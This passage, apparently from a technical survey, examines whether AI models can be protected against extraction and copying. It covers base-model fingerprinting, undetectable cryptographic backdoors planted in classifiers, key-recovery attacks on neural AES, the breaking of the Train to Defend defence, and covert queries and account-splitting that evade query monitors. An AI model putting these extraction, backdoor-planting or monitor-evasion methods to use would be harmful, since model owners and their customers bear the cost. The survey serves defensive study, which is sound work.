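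Researchers disagree about whether the shared base is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same starting weights, because otherwise they don't share the internal structures that carry the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that did not share their initial weights, training text, size or architecture. Those models were pretrained but not post-trained, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that researchers observe the effect most consistently when both models derive from the same model, which seems the safest conclusion for now.

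The result matters when an owner hopes to protect a skill by refusing questions about it, because answers to other questions can still reveal part of the skill to someone with the right base model. Without those refusals, a thief who wants a model that counts letters would just ask the owner's model to count letters.

### Identifying the base

Hiding the name of the base model gives an owner very little protection. If the base is one of a million public models, identifying it takes about 20 bits of information, and the attacker can test the likely candidates one by one.

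An attacker can sometimes identify a model's base without a test. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) points out that people who publish a LoRA update normally name its base, because the update doesn't work without it. For a model behind an interface, the attacker can compare its outputs with those of each possible parent, since fine-tuned models tend to give answers similar to those of their base. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that does this.

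Suppose, for example, that unrelated models predict the same next word on 40 percent of 1,000 prompts, and that the target matches one candidate on 65 percent. The sampling error is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 25-point difference.

The published test needs only queries. Of the relationships it reported, 90 to 95 percent were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real ones. Two later methods use more information about the base model but only generated text from the suspect model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses the base model's weights, and *Stemma* (2026) uses its logits.

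These methods are usually meant to let the developer of a base model find out who has built on it. An attacker can also run them, because anyone can get the necessary access to a public base model. The main caveat is that *Stemma* assumes the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the test. An owner might defeat it by filtering or altering the model's answers, but would have to do so without making the model worse for customers.

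### Targets without a public base

Many leading commercial models have no public base. An attacker may still have a public model with a similar architecture and similar training data, but subtracting its weights from the target's would not give a small Δ. Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Two training runs with different random starting weights are unlikely to produce the same order, so the difference between their weights is generally about as large as the weights themselves. The attacker therefore can't use the public model to set up equations for the target's last layer or for Δ.

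A thief often doesn't need these equations, as the XLNet copy of BERT shows. The small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions didn't share R1's base either. For these purposes, a strong unrelated model is a good substitute for the target's own base and can be better than a weak model from the same family.

A base different from the target's is a poorer substitute when the copy has to match the target on unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues trained a copy from a different base on the target's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have. The copy's predictions were closer to the target's on images from the task than on unrelated images from the web, which they attribute to the different bases. But the BERT models that differed only in their random seeds also gave different predictions on nonsense inputs, so even the right base doesn't determine how a target behaves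 on such inputs.

Having the base model also doesn't help an attacker recover private records that the fine-tuned model memorised during fine-tuning, or the key of a pseudorandom function that the owner planted in it.

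## Building a hard function into a model on purpose

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights that are provably hard to copy, but an owner could add such weights by hand. The owner would choose a random secret key, build a small network that computes a pseudorandom function (PRF) with that key, and attach it to the trained model. No efficient attacker could then copy the combined network exactly. Whether this protects anything worth stealing depends on what the owner must still provide to paying customers.

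### Cryptography inside a working classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a classifier can contain a cryptographic function and still work normally. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

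The backdoor relies on digital signatures. Whoever holds a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but not forge one. The company attaches a network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, this network determines the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even by reading the weights. An attacker who queries the backdoored classifier therefore gets the original's answers every time, so copying the useful behaviour is exactly as easy as it was before the backdoor was added.

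Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from people who can inspect all the weights. They used a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons each compute the cosine of a randomly weighted sum. The saboteur picks the weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. Telling these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. But anyone trying to tell them apart already has the weights, so this theorem has no bearing on extraction.

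In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) connected backdoors to learning through a game. A saboteur changes a function at a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else, and a defender must tell whether a given input is the trigger. If an efficient algorithm can learn the function's class from samples, the defender can learn the function, predict its output at the suspicious input and compare this with the model's actual output. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. So a saboteur can be sure of hiding a trigger only in a class that is hard to learn. However, hardness of learning is again a property of the class, and the original function may still be easy to copy.

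### Keys that leak through fractional inputs

An owner who plants a key must also keep it secret. Adi Shamir points out in the slides for *Deep Neural Cryptography* that Goldwasser and colleagues considered only inputs of zeros and ones. Real networks also accept other numbers.

A function that is hard to extract using only 0s and 1s can be easy to extract using real numbers. For example, when its inputs are 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 0, 1) and 0 everywhere else. For a neuron like this with n inputs, finding the input that gives 1 takes on the order of 2^n queries if the attacker can send only 0s and 1s, but n queries are enough with real numbers. In the three-input case, the attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to a single coordinate in each query. The outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and the positive outputs show where the 1s are.

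In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in neural-network implementations of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES begins by combining each input bit x with a key bit k, giving 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The natural way to do this with neurons is ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x), which equals the distance between x and k. If k is 0, inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 both give 0.1, so the rest of the cipher behaves identically. If k is 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the final outputs usually differ. An attacker can therefore recover the key one bit at a time by comparing the outputs for these two inputs.

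Restricting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. AES next passes each byte through a fixed lookup table, which returns eight zeros only for 01010010. When the table is built from neurons like the one above, small changes to this value don't affect the output, though small changes to other values usually do. The attacker tries different input bytes until small changes no longer affect the output. If that happens at 11000110, the key byte is the XOR of 11000110 and 01010010, which is 10010100. In the experiments, the attack always recovered the full 128-bit key.

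Gerault and colleagues then built a version that they prove secure. As in the query theorem's lift, the network outputs zero whenever an input is too far from 0 or 1, which here means between about 1/3 and 2/3. This adds only a constant number of layers, and neurons in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs.

However, the proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Kim and Lee recovered the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 queries in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026). They used an input value that the network fails to turn into a proper bit, and such a value exists in every common number format from 16 to 64 bits.

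The step that is supposed to turn x into a bit, 3 × (ReLU(x − 0.33) − ReLU(x − 0.66)), shows how this can happen. For x = 1,500, the correct result is 0.99, or 1 with exact thirds. But the standard 16-bit format can store only whole numbers at this size, so the two ReLU terms round to 1,500 and 1,499, and the result is 3. This example is invented, and Kim and Lee's value may be different. They blocked their attack by forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 before this step, but the whole construction still lacks a security proof in finite precision.

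Researchers disagree about how much of the key attackers can recover from the unprotected networks. AES-256 has a 256-bit key, and its first round uses only half of it. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, claims to recover the whole key with a number of queries that grows only linearly with the number of rounds. Kim and Lee say that the known attacks recover only the first half, and they themselves need about 2^39 queries to recover the second.

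These attacks are a good reason to be careful when planting a PRF, but they aren't the main problem with using one against copying.

### Unused inputs and scrambled answers

The least disruptive way to use a planted PRF is to put it where no customer will notice. For example, an image classifier could answer normally unless the top row of pixels contains a certain code, in which case it returns PRF bits. Copying the classifier exactly would then be infeasible.

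But a thief can ignore those images. If they make up one in a million inputs, a copy that guesses on them matches the service on 99.99995 percent of all inputs, and on every input that customers send.

The planted function doesn't help the owner recognise a stolen copy either, unless the thief took the weights. A copy made by querying the model with ordinary images doesn't learn the PRF.

An owner could instead scramble every answer. A service that answers yes or no might flip the answer to x whenever the PRF's output at x is 1. Someone without the key sees answers that look like coin tosses and can't learn anything about the model from them.

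Customers can't use scrambled answers, so the owner has to give them the key or software that unscrambles them. An attacker can become a customer and turn each scrambled answer into one clean answer, so every extraction attack on the original service still works with the same number of queries. Giving each customer a different key doesn't help, because the attacker needs only their own. Scrambling therefore protects against eavesdroppers, as ordinary encryption of the connection already does, but not against the people Anthropic accuses of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts.

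### Mixing pseudorandom bits into ordinary answers

The remaining option is to make unpredictable some of the answers that customers use. Suppose the service replaces a share p of its yes-or-no answers with PRF bits, using a second PRF to select the affected inputs. The same input always gets the same answer, so the attacker can't remove the errors by repeating queries.

If the service replaces a fraction p of its answers with PRF bits, about p/2 of all its answers change, because a PRF bit matches the clean model's answer about half the time. With p at 20 percent, the service replaces 200 of every 1,000 answers, and about 100 of them change. If the clean model is right 95 percent of the time, the service is right 86 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

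No efficient copy can predict the replaced answers better than by guessing, so its agreement with the service on new inputs can't exceed 1 − p/2, or 90 percent in this example. But a thief has no reason to copy the errors. A copy that learns the clean model's behaviour is right 95 percent of the time, which makes it more accurate than the service.

Learning from partly wrong answers takes more queries. If the attacker's algorithm works by averaging over many answers, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, and the attacker needs about 1/(1 − p)² times as many queries to see it equally clearly:

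| Share replaced | Answers made wrong | Queries, compared with clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1.04 times |
| 20% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 45% | 100 times |

To make the attack a hundred times more expensive, the owner has to sell answers that are barely better than coin tosses.

The security of the PRF even helps the attacker. Suppose some efficient algorithm can learn the clean behaviour when the replaced answers are truly random. If it failed with PRF bits, anyone who knew the clean model could tell PRF bits from truly random ones by running the algorithm and comparing the resulting copy with the clean model. No efficient test can do that, so the algorithm must work about equally well with PRF bits.

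An attacker may also be able to correct individual answers by submitting five slightly different versions of the same photograph and taking the majority answer. If the clean model gives all five the same answer and each response is independently wrong with probability 10 percent, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. The owner could prevent this by giving groups of similar inputs the same PRF bit, but then honest customers can't correct the errors either.

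Mixing would do more damage to attacks that recover exact weights. For example, a single wrong answer can send a hard-label attack's search for the decision boundary in the wrong direction. An owner who cares only about keeping the weights secret might therefore accept a small p, though an attacker could probably adapt by checking nearby points.

### The trade-off and what a proof would need

These designs suggest a general trade-off. A customer pays for answers because they are informative about something, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and an informative answer is also a useful training label. PRF bits contain no such information, so replacing answers with them hurts customers at least as much as thieves. The conjecture would be roughly this:

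If an efficient algorithm can learn the model's useful behaviour from the answers customers receive, no planted function can make the best efficiently learned copy much less useful than the service.

As worded, this is almost true by definition, because the premise includes whatever errors the planting introduces. To prove something stronger, a theorist would have to start from the clean model alone, define usefulness on the inputs customers actually send, and prove that the clean behaviour is learnable on those inputs. The theorist would then have to show that it stays learnable however a function is planted, as long as the service remains useful.

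The last step is difficult because the argument about PRF bits covers only errors that look random. An owner could choose where to put the errors, for instance on the inputs from which an attacker would learn most, and algorithms that tolerate random errors can fail when the errors are chosen deliberately. Nobody has proven that the behaviour of real models is learnable in this sense either, but the owner learned it from data, which is good evidence that it is.

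Some assumption of this kind is essential because the trade-off does not exist for every service. A company that sells authentication codes computed with a secret key is selling the PRF's outputs themselves. Each output is useful to the customer who requested it, and no attacker can predict the next one. The trade-off arises for image classifiers and language models because their customers want something that can be learned from data.

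### Training neurons to resemble each other

An owner might leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged and try to make its weights awkward to recover. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed a defence of this kind, aimed at the attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights from bends in its output. These attacks work by isolating one neuron at a time, so Kurian and Aysu train the neurons in a layer to have similar weights. They minimise

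ordinary loss + λ × (sum of squared differences between neurons' weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons with weights (2, −3) and (2.1, −2.8) contribute 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the sum. Their formula compares each neuron only with the next one, although the text describes comparing all pairs. Since the attacks go through the network layer by layer, Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough. The defence adds no computation when the model answers queries.

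They tested the protection on 13 small networks, seven of them trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. An existing attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but could not extract the protected ones within 48 hours. The accuracy of the MNIST networks changed by less than 1 percentage point, and sometimes improved. But the unprotected MNIST networks classified only 70 to 91 percent of digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST, so the effect on a good classifier's accuracy could be different.

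The proposed explanation for the result is that similar neurons switch on and off together, so the attacker measures a mixture of their weights. This explanation should be strongest for identical neurons, but it is least convincing there. If two neurons both have weights (2, −3) and contribute to the output with factors 1 and 4, the bend is proportional to 5 × (2, −3). The attacker gets the right ratio between the weights and can replace both neurons with one.

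The penalty is also an imperfect measure of similarity. Dividing all the weights and constants in the first layer by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but makes the first layer's penalty 100 times smaller. In one protected network, the first-layer weights shrank from a range of about ±2.5 to ±0.2, and this shrinkage may explain some of the fall in the penalty.

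Kurian and Aysu estimate the attack's chance of success as the probability that a random input turns on exactly one neuron in the least similar pair. For one network, the defence reduced this probability from 0.74 to 0.0017. But about one random input in 590 still turns on only one of the two neurons, and the attack on the unprotected version of that network used over five million queries.

In NC State's press release, *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Aysu said that the attack "essentially doesn't have a path forward", though he expected people to find a way around the defence eventually. The paper is more cautious, stating that the attack still takes polynomial time and that the defence "does not improve the theoretical security".

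### How a different grouping rule broke the defence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found the way around the defense by checking which step of the attack had failed. They tested several step sizes near the critical points of six protected MNIST networks. With the three smallest sizes, no step ever switched two first-layer neurons at once. With a step of 0.0001, this happened 15 times in about 300,000 on one network and never on the other five. The attacker could therefore still measure the neurons separately, even though they were similar.

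The attack failed later, at the step that groups measurements by neuron. Each measurement gives a neuron's weights up to an unknown scale. The original rule matched two measurements if their weight ratios agreed in enough coordinates, about ten for 784 inputs. The attack then merged all measurements connected by a chain of matches. In four protected networks that Wu and colleagues examined, false matches joined all the neurons in the first layer into a single group. The unprotected versions had no false matches.

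Their replacement, SimBreak, fits a single scale to all the coordinates and checks how much disagreement remains. For example, a rule that needed only three matching coordinates would group the measurements (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, −5), since the first three coordinates of the second are double those of the first. SimBreak would reject the match because no single factor fits all four. It also requires the neurons' constants to agree at the same scale, which separates neurons with parallel weight vectors but different constants.

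The attack recovered none of the first-layer neurons in the six networks with the old rule, but all of them with SimBreak. The relative error with SimBreak was at most 2^−22.27, or about 2 parts in 10 million. The attack then needed 27 to 200 critical points per network, and Wu and colleagues did not have to change how it collected its measurements.

This convincingly breaks the barrier that Kurian and Aysu described, but it isn't a full extraction. Wu and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights and constants only up to scale and sign. They did not report recovering the signs, the later layers or a working copy. All six networks were trained on MNIST, had 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer and returned raw outputs. Still, if the defence protects later layers only by hiding the first, an attacker who also recovers the signs should be able to extract the later layers as usual.

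### Known attacks and hard problems

A 48-hour test measures how one program performs against a defence that the program's designers had never seen. A reduction to a hard problem is much stronger evidence, because it also covers attackers who know the defence and use methods nobody has invented yet. Kurian and Aysu have no reduction connecting the task of separating similar neurons to a problem that researchers believe is hard, and SimBreak separates such neurons with a least-squares fit.

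Attacks have also overcome other defences against weight recovery. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues wrote that adding noise, detecting the attack or returning only labels would "easily break" their method. They were right about that method, but later attacks worked from labels alone. Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures, but Noman and others, whom Wu and colleagues cite, got around this by measuring over longer intervals.

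A defence with a reduction can also fail, as Kim and Lee's attack on the protected AES network shows. That defence failed because its proof relies on the assumption that computers calculate with exact real numbers. The proof still holds under that assumption, so researchers know what they have to repair. When a defence without a reduction survives testing, the owner can't tell whether the problem is hard or the testers used the wrong grouping rule.

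Even a perfect version of the similarity defence would leave the model's answers almost unchanged, so a thief could still train a copy on those answers without recovering any of its weights.

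## What a provable guarantee could rest on

A guarantee against copying has to limit what attackers can learn from the model's answers or make those answers impractical to collect. Some proposed guarantees require the model to be hard to learn, while others depend on how many bits the answers reveal or how much computing time it takes to collect them, and would hold even if learning were easy.

### What the owner has to state

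*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out that defences which alter a model's outputs have no shared threat model. This makes it difficult to compare them, or to decide whether an attack has broken one. A complete guarantee would specify:

1. The distribution from which the target comes, such as the models that the owner's training process could have produced.
2. The attacker's access, including which inputs they may send and whether the answers include scores.
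3. What the attacker already knows, such as a public base model, similar data or the details of the defence.
4. The success it rules out, for example a copy that agrees with the target on 95 percent of customers' inputs.
5. The number of queries and the amount of computation below which every attack fails.
6. The quality of service that honest customers keep.

Without the last item, an owner could get perfect security by answering every query with a coin toss.

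Even a careful definition can leave out most of this list. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) defines extraction as a game. The attacker knows which class the model belongs to, sends at most q queries and outputs a copy, and wins if the copy's error is at most ε. An algorithm counts as an extraction attack on the class only if it wins with high probability against *every* model in it. Because this standard is so demanding, proving that no such attack exists would give model owners only a weak guarantee, worst-case hardness. The game also puts no limit on the attacker's computation.

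### Watching the queries

An owner could leave the answers unchanged and monitor the queries, blocking any customer who seems to be copying the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes one such monitor, PRADA, which assumes that the distances between an honest customer's queries follow a normal distribution. The paper notes that PRADA doesn't generalise to attackers who send only natural images.

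A monitor should be complete, meaning that it serves honest customers, and sound, meaning that it stops anyone who would otherwise extract the model. A simple way to get provable security from such a monitor is to have it serve only customers whose queries look like independent draws from a fixed distribution. An attacker then seems to have nothing better than sample access, so extraction should fail if the owner's models are hard on average to learn from samples of that distribution. Theorems about learning from samples, such as the one for random weights, would become relevant to an owner whose customers choose their inputs.

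The monitor makes a difference only if a model is hard to learn from samples but easy to learn from chosen queries. If samples are enough, an attacker can extract the model with ordinary queries that never arouse suspicion. If even chosen queries are not enough, the owner doesn't need a monitor.

The weakness is that the monitor can check only whether the queries look random to someone who doesn't know how the attacker made them.

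### Useful queries that look random

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) showed that an attacker can sometimes hide useful queries among innocent ones. It calls a learning algorithm covert if an efficient program, given only random examples of the target, could produce a fake record of the algorithm's queries and answers that no efficient observer could tell from the real one. An efficient observer who watches the algorithm therefore learns nothing it couldn't have learned from random examples.

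Their basic technique is to mask each query. Suppose the target outputs the parity of bits 1 and 4 of a five-bit input, and the attacker wants its answer at 10000, which reveals whether bit 1 is in the secret subset. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Send random inputs, including 10110 and 11001. The target answers 0 and 1.
2. Secretly pick these two inputs and add them bit by bit modulo 2, which gives 01111.
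3. Flip a random bit, here the second, to get the mask 00111.
4. Add the mask to 10000 and send the result, 10111. The target answers 0.
5. Add the answers to the two secretly chosen inputs, 0 and 1, to this 0. The result is 1, so bit 1 is in the subset.

This works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. The result was still correct because the flipped bit is outside the subset. Flipping bit 4, which is in the subset, would have made it wrong. In Canetti and Karchmer's construction, the subset contains only about √n of the n bits and the noise is low, which lets the attacker decode the answers.

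The monitor receives the query 10111 but no record of which earlier inputs the attacker added or which bits they flipped. To tell such queries from random ones, it would have to solve a version of Learning Parity with Noise, the presumably hard problem of learning noisy parities from random examples.

If an efficient monitor serves 99 percent of customers who send uniformly random inputs, it must serve covert attackers almost exactly as often, because any noticeable difference would let the monitor be used to solve the hard problem. So if the assumption holds, and a covert algorithm exists for the owner's class of models, no efficient monitor that accepts random inputs can be both complete and sound.

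Canetti and Karchmer prove that covert algorithms exist for noisy parities and for decision trees of polynomial size. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about the input, in which each answer determines either the next question or the output. The result for trees requires a stronger assumption, that Learning Parity with Noise takes nearly exponential time, but it also applies to targets that aren't trees. For any function of n bits, the algorithm finds a predictor about as accurate as the best small tree, so it would copy a neural network that such a tree imitates well.

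Several cases remain open. The theorem for trees assumes uniformly random strings of bits. On a photograph service these would look like static, which a monitor could block without turning away any honest customers. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU networks with real inputs. The attacks that recover their weights send many nearly identical points, and it isn't obvious how to disguise these. The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give a number of queries for a model of a particular size.

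These gaps are a weak basis for a defence, though. Attackers who train a copy on natural images already send the sort of input customers send, and they need no cryptography to do it. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds that attackers can divide their queries among several accounts, which defeats monitors that track each user separately.

An owner might prefer to give suspicious customers false answers. Canetti and Karchmer have a version of covert learning for this case too, if the attacker has some genuine examples from elsewhere. The attacker alternates between useful queries and tests whose answers they can check. The owner can't tell which is which, so an owner who lies often enough to spoil the copy will probably fail a test.

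### Does every useful model leak enough to copy?

Honest customers need mostly correct answers, and this supports a broader argument against guarantees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe that any algorithm that learns a class of models from chosen queries is already an extraction attack on that class. They also prove that adding moderate noise to the answers gives little protection.

Their result is about yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose that q queries are enough to learn the clean model with failure probability δ, and that the service flips each answer with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below 1/2. The attacker can repeat every query and take the majority answer. This succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ and takes

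8 / (1 − 2ρ)² × q × ln(q/δ)

queries. For q = 900, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.4, that is about 2.1 million. If ρ is 1/2 or more on every input, the attack fails, but customers would do at least as well by tossing a coin.

In practice, attackers can do much better than this formula. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 input features and a flat decision boundary. Without noise, this took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. When the service flipped 40 percent of its answers, an algorithm designed to handle noise needed 36,546 queries, or $3.65.

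The proof relies on three premises:

1. An efficient algorithm can learn the model from clean answers.
2. Every input gets the right answer more than half the time.
3. The noise is fresh each time, so repeating a query helps.

The theorem depends mainly on its first premise, which fails for a service that sells authentication codes. It therefore shows that moderate noise can't protect a learnable model, but not that every useful model is learnable. For deep networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that analysing how each query narrows down the possible models is very complicated.

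An owner can violate the second premise by concentrating the noise on a few inputs. In a defence by Alabdulmohsin and others, the service draws a slightly different flat boundary for each query. Almost all inputs still get the right answer, but those very close to the true boundary get an almost random one. Efficient attacks query exactly these inputs, and the attacks that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried against this defence failed.

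A cruder attack succeeded. The attacker sends random points from all directions, multiplies each point by its answer (+1 or −1) and averages the results. This average is perpendicular to the boundary, because positive answers come mostly from one side and negative answers from the other. Extracting a boundary to within an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or about $1 at the same price per query. An error of 0.001 took around 10 million queries, or $1,000, so the defence made a precise copy considerably more expensive than a rough one.

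*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) compares the attacker's copy directly with the service customers get. Suppose the owner answers 20 percent of inputs by coin toss, so customers get the model's own answer 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that another model in the class disagrees with the real one on exactly those inputs. Both models fit the answers equally well, so an attacker who looks only for the best fit has to guess between a perfect copy and one that is wrong 20 percent of the time. On average the copy is right 90 percent of the time, the same as the service.

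In this theorem the copy is exactly as good as the service, which would be enough for most attackers. An attacker who knows the task could do better than the theorem allows, since a model that is wrong throughout a whole region may be implausible. Outside this theorem, the copy and the service need not be equally good. Xian and colleagues give two numerical examples with a flat boundary in three dimensions. In the first, customers got the model's answer 86 percent of the time and the copy matched the model on 92 percent of inputs. In the second, the figures were 98 and 90 percent. The second owner did better because the attacker's queries came mostly from one side of the boundary, which the defence was designed to exploit.

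### Hiding the scores

If an interface returns scores, the owner can alter them without changing the predicted class. Tang and colleagues designed their defence, ModelGuard, for an attacker who knows exactly how it works and has unlimited queries and computing power.

The stronger version of ModelGuard groups similar answers and returns one representative for each group. For example, the scores (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) might both come back as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The owner adds new groups as answers arrive but always uses the oldest group that fits, so the same input gets the same answer every time. If the answer changed when a new group appeared, the attacker would learn that the true scores lie near the border between two groups.

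Tang and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well any attacker can recover the true scores. For a single score, the average squared error is at least

e^(2h) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy of the score given the altered answer, which measures the attacker's remaining uncertainty. If the attacker knows only that the score lies somewhere in an interval of width 0.1, all values being equally likely, then h is ln 0.1 and the typical error is at least 0.024. The paper's formula covers all the scores of all the answers together. Since the scores in an answer add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, and the formula is informative only if it leaves that score out.

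This bound needs no assumption about hardness. But it limits how well the attacker recovers the scores, and a thief wants a copy that classifies images correctly. Tang and colleagues measured the accuracy of copies in experiments, in which attackers sent 50,000 natural images to each target. These are the results of the most successful attack in each case:

| Images | Target's accuracy | Copy, no defence | Copy, winning class only | Copy, ModelGuard |
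|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Birds (CUB200) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR100) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 59.7% |

ModelGuard protects about as well as returning no scores, but still gives customers roughly correct ones, so it is a good option for an owner whose customers need scores. However, no defence that preserves the winning class can protect much better, because the attacker can always discard the scores and train on the classes. On the object images, the simplest attack of this kind produced a copy with 72.5 percent accuracy.

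### Altered text

Similar claims exist for language models. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* derives lower bounds on a student model's error from the amount of noise and the number of queries. It claims that for certain kinds of noise, no attacker making polynomially many queries can get the error below a constant. Noise that averages out over repeated queries can't have this effect, so the result's value depends on which kinds of noise can and whether customers would accept them.

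*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* claims that a student's loss grows at least as fast as the square of how strongly the owner perturbs the logits. But a student can reproduce the probabilities badly and still give the right answer. For example, if the owner halves all the logits, the probabilities of two candidate tokens change from 80 and 20 percent to 67 and 33 percent. The same token is still preferred, and an attacker who knows the rule can undo the change by doubling the logits.

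Experiments with language models give little reason for optimism. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that rewrite or withhold parts of a model's answers, including paraphrases at three strengths, and found that most barely hindered copying. Removing the written-out reasoning did hinder it in mathematics, reducing the student model's score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent, but had no such effect in programming, where the finished code is itself a worked solution.

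Defences that keep the reasoning but distort it can make it very hard for users to follow, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports for one such defence. The paper also contains a theorem about how easily someone can detect that stretches of text have been deleted, under the simplifying assumption that each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. The theorem does not cover whether a student model can learn from the remaining text.

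### Counting bits

Limiting the information in each answer gives a guarantee that holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, and the attacker initially considers every combination of values equally likely. Recovering all the weights then requires 1.6 × 10^10 bits of information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token answer carries at most about 16,600 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least about 960,000 such answers to recover all the weights.

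The proof is a counting argument. N answers can take at most 2^(16,610 × N) different values, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. The attacker's guess depends only on those values and the attacker's own random choices. With 963,000 answers, the attacker is still about 4.9 million bits short of the full weights, so the probability of guessing them all correctly is at most about 2^−4,900,000.

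A million answers is not many. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost less than $10,000. The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved more than 150 times as many exchanges. An attacker could need many more than a million answers, because language is predictable and each token usually gives far less than 16.6 bits of information. At 2 bits per token, exact recovery would take at least 8 million answers. But the attacker could look for prompts with less predictable answers.

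The bound also falls quickly if the weights are compressible. When the owner has fine-tuned a public model with a rank-8 update, the unknown part of each 4,096 by 4,096 layer is only about a million bits, which fit in 64 answers. If the attacker has the owner's data and training code, the only unknown might be a 64-bit random seed, which four tokens could carry. Finding the seed might still require an impossible number of training runs, but the protection then comes from the amount of computation required rather than from a lack of information.

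Returning scores weakens the bound further. With a 16-bit score for every token in the vocabulary, an answer of 1,000 tokens contains up to 1.6 billion bits, so ten answers could in principle hold all the weights. The hidden vector determines the scores, so in a model of width 4,096, an attacker who already knows the final layer gets at most 65,536 bits per token. Even then, the minimum falls to about 244 answers.

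*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) proves that students learn faster when the teacher reveals more than labels. If a student sees only the teacher's labels, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to √(number of inputs × number of labels / number of samples), so halving it takes four times as many samples. In this setting, the student can learn nothing about one input from another, as with memorised random records, but most models that companies sell are valuable because their inputs are related.

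Approximate copying is the most serious problem for an information bound, because a thief needs only enough bits to tell apart models that behave differently on customers' inputs. This is why Jagielski and colleagues could make a good copy of the house-number classifier from only 250 answers.

There are lower bounds for approximate copies too. They depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which it needs at least about

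d × (ν + ε) / ε²

random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ν is the target's own error rate and ε is how much worse the copy may be. With d at a million, ν at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, this comes to 600 million examples. But the difficult distribution may depend on the algorithm, so this is another worst-case result, and real photographs can be far easier.

An information bound is most useful for memorised private records, provided that the owner limits how many each customer can request.

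### Charging for answers in computing time

The remaining option is to accept that copying is possible and make it require a lot of computation. Dziedzic and colleagues propose that a service require customers to solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The service sends a string, and the customer must find an ending for it that makes a hash, a standard scrambling function, output a result beginning with k zeros. The only known method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average. The service can check the solution by computing the hash once.

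The puzzles get harder as the estimated total information a customer has gained about the private data rises further above that of a typical honest user. To estimate how much each answer reveals, the owner trains up to 250 smaller models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on the query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals.

Dziedzic and colleagues aimed to keep the total time for honest users below twice the original, and they report increases of up to a hundredfold or more for many attackers. These are some of their results for a classifier of house numbers:

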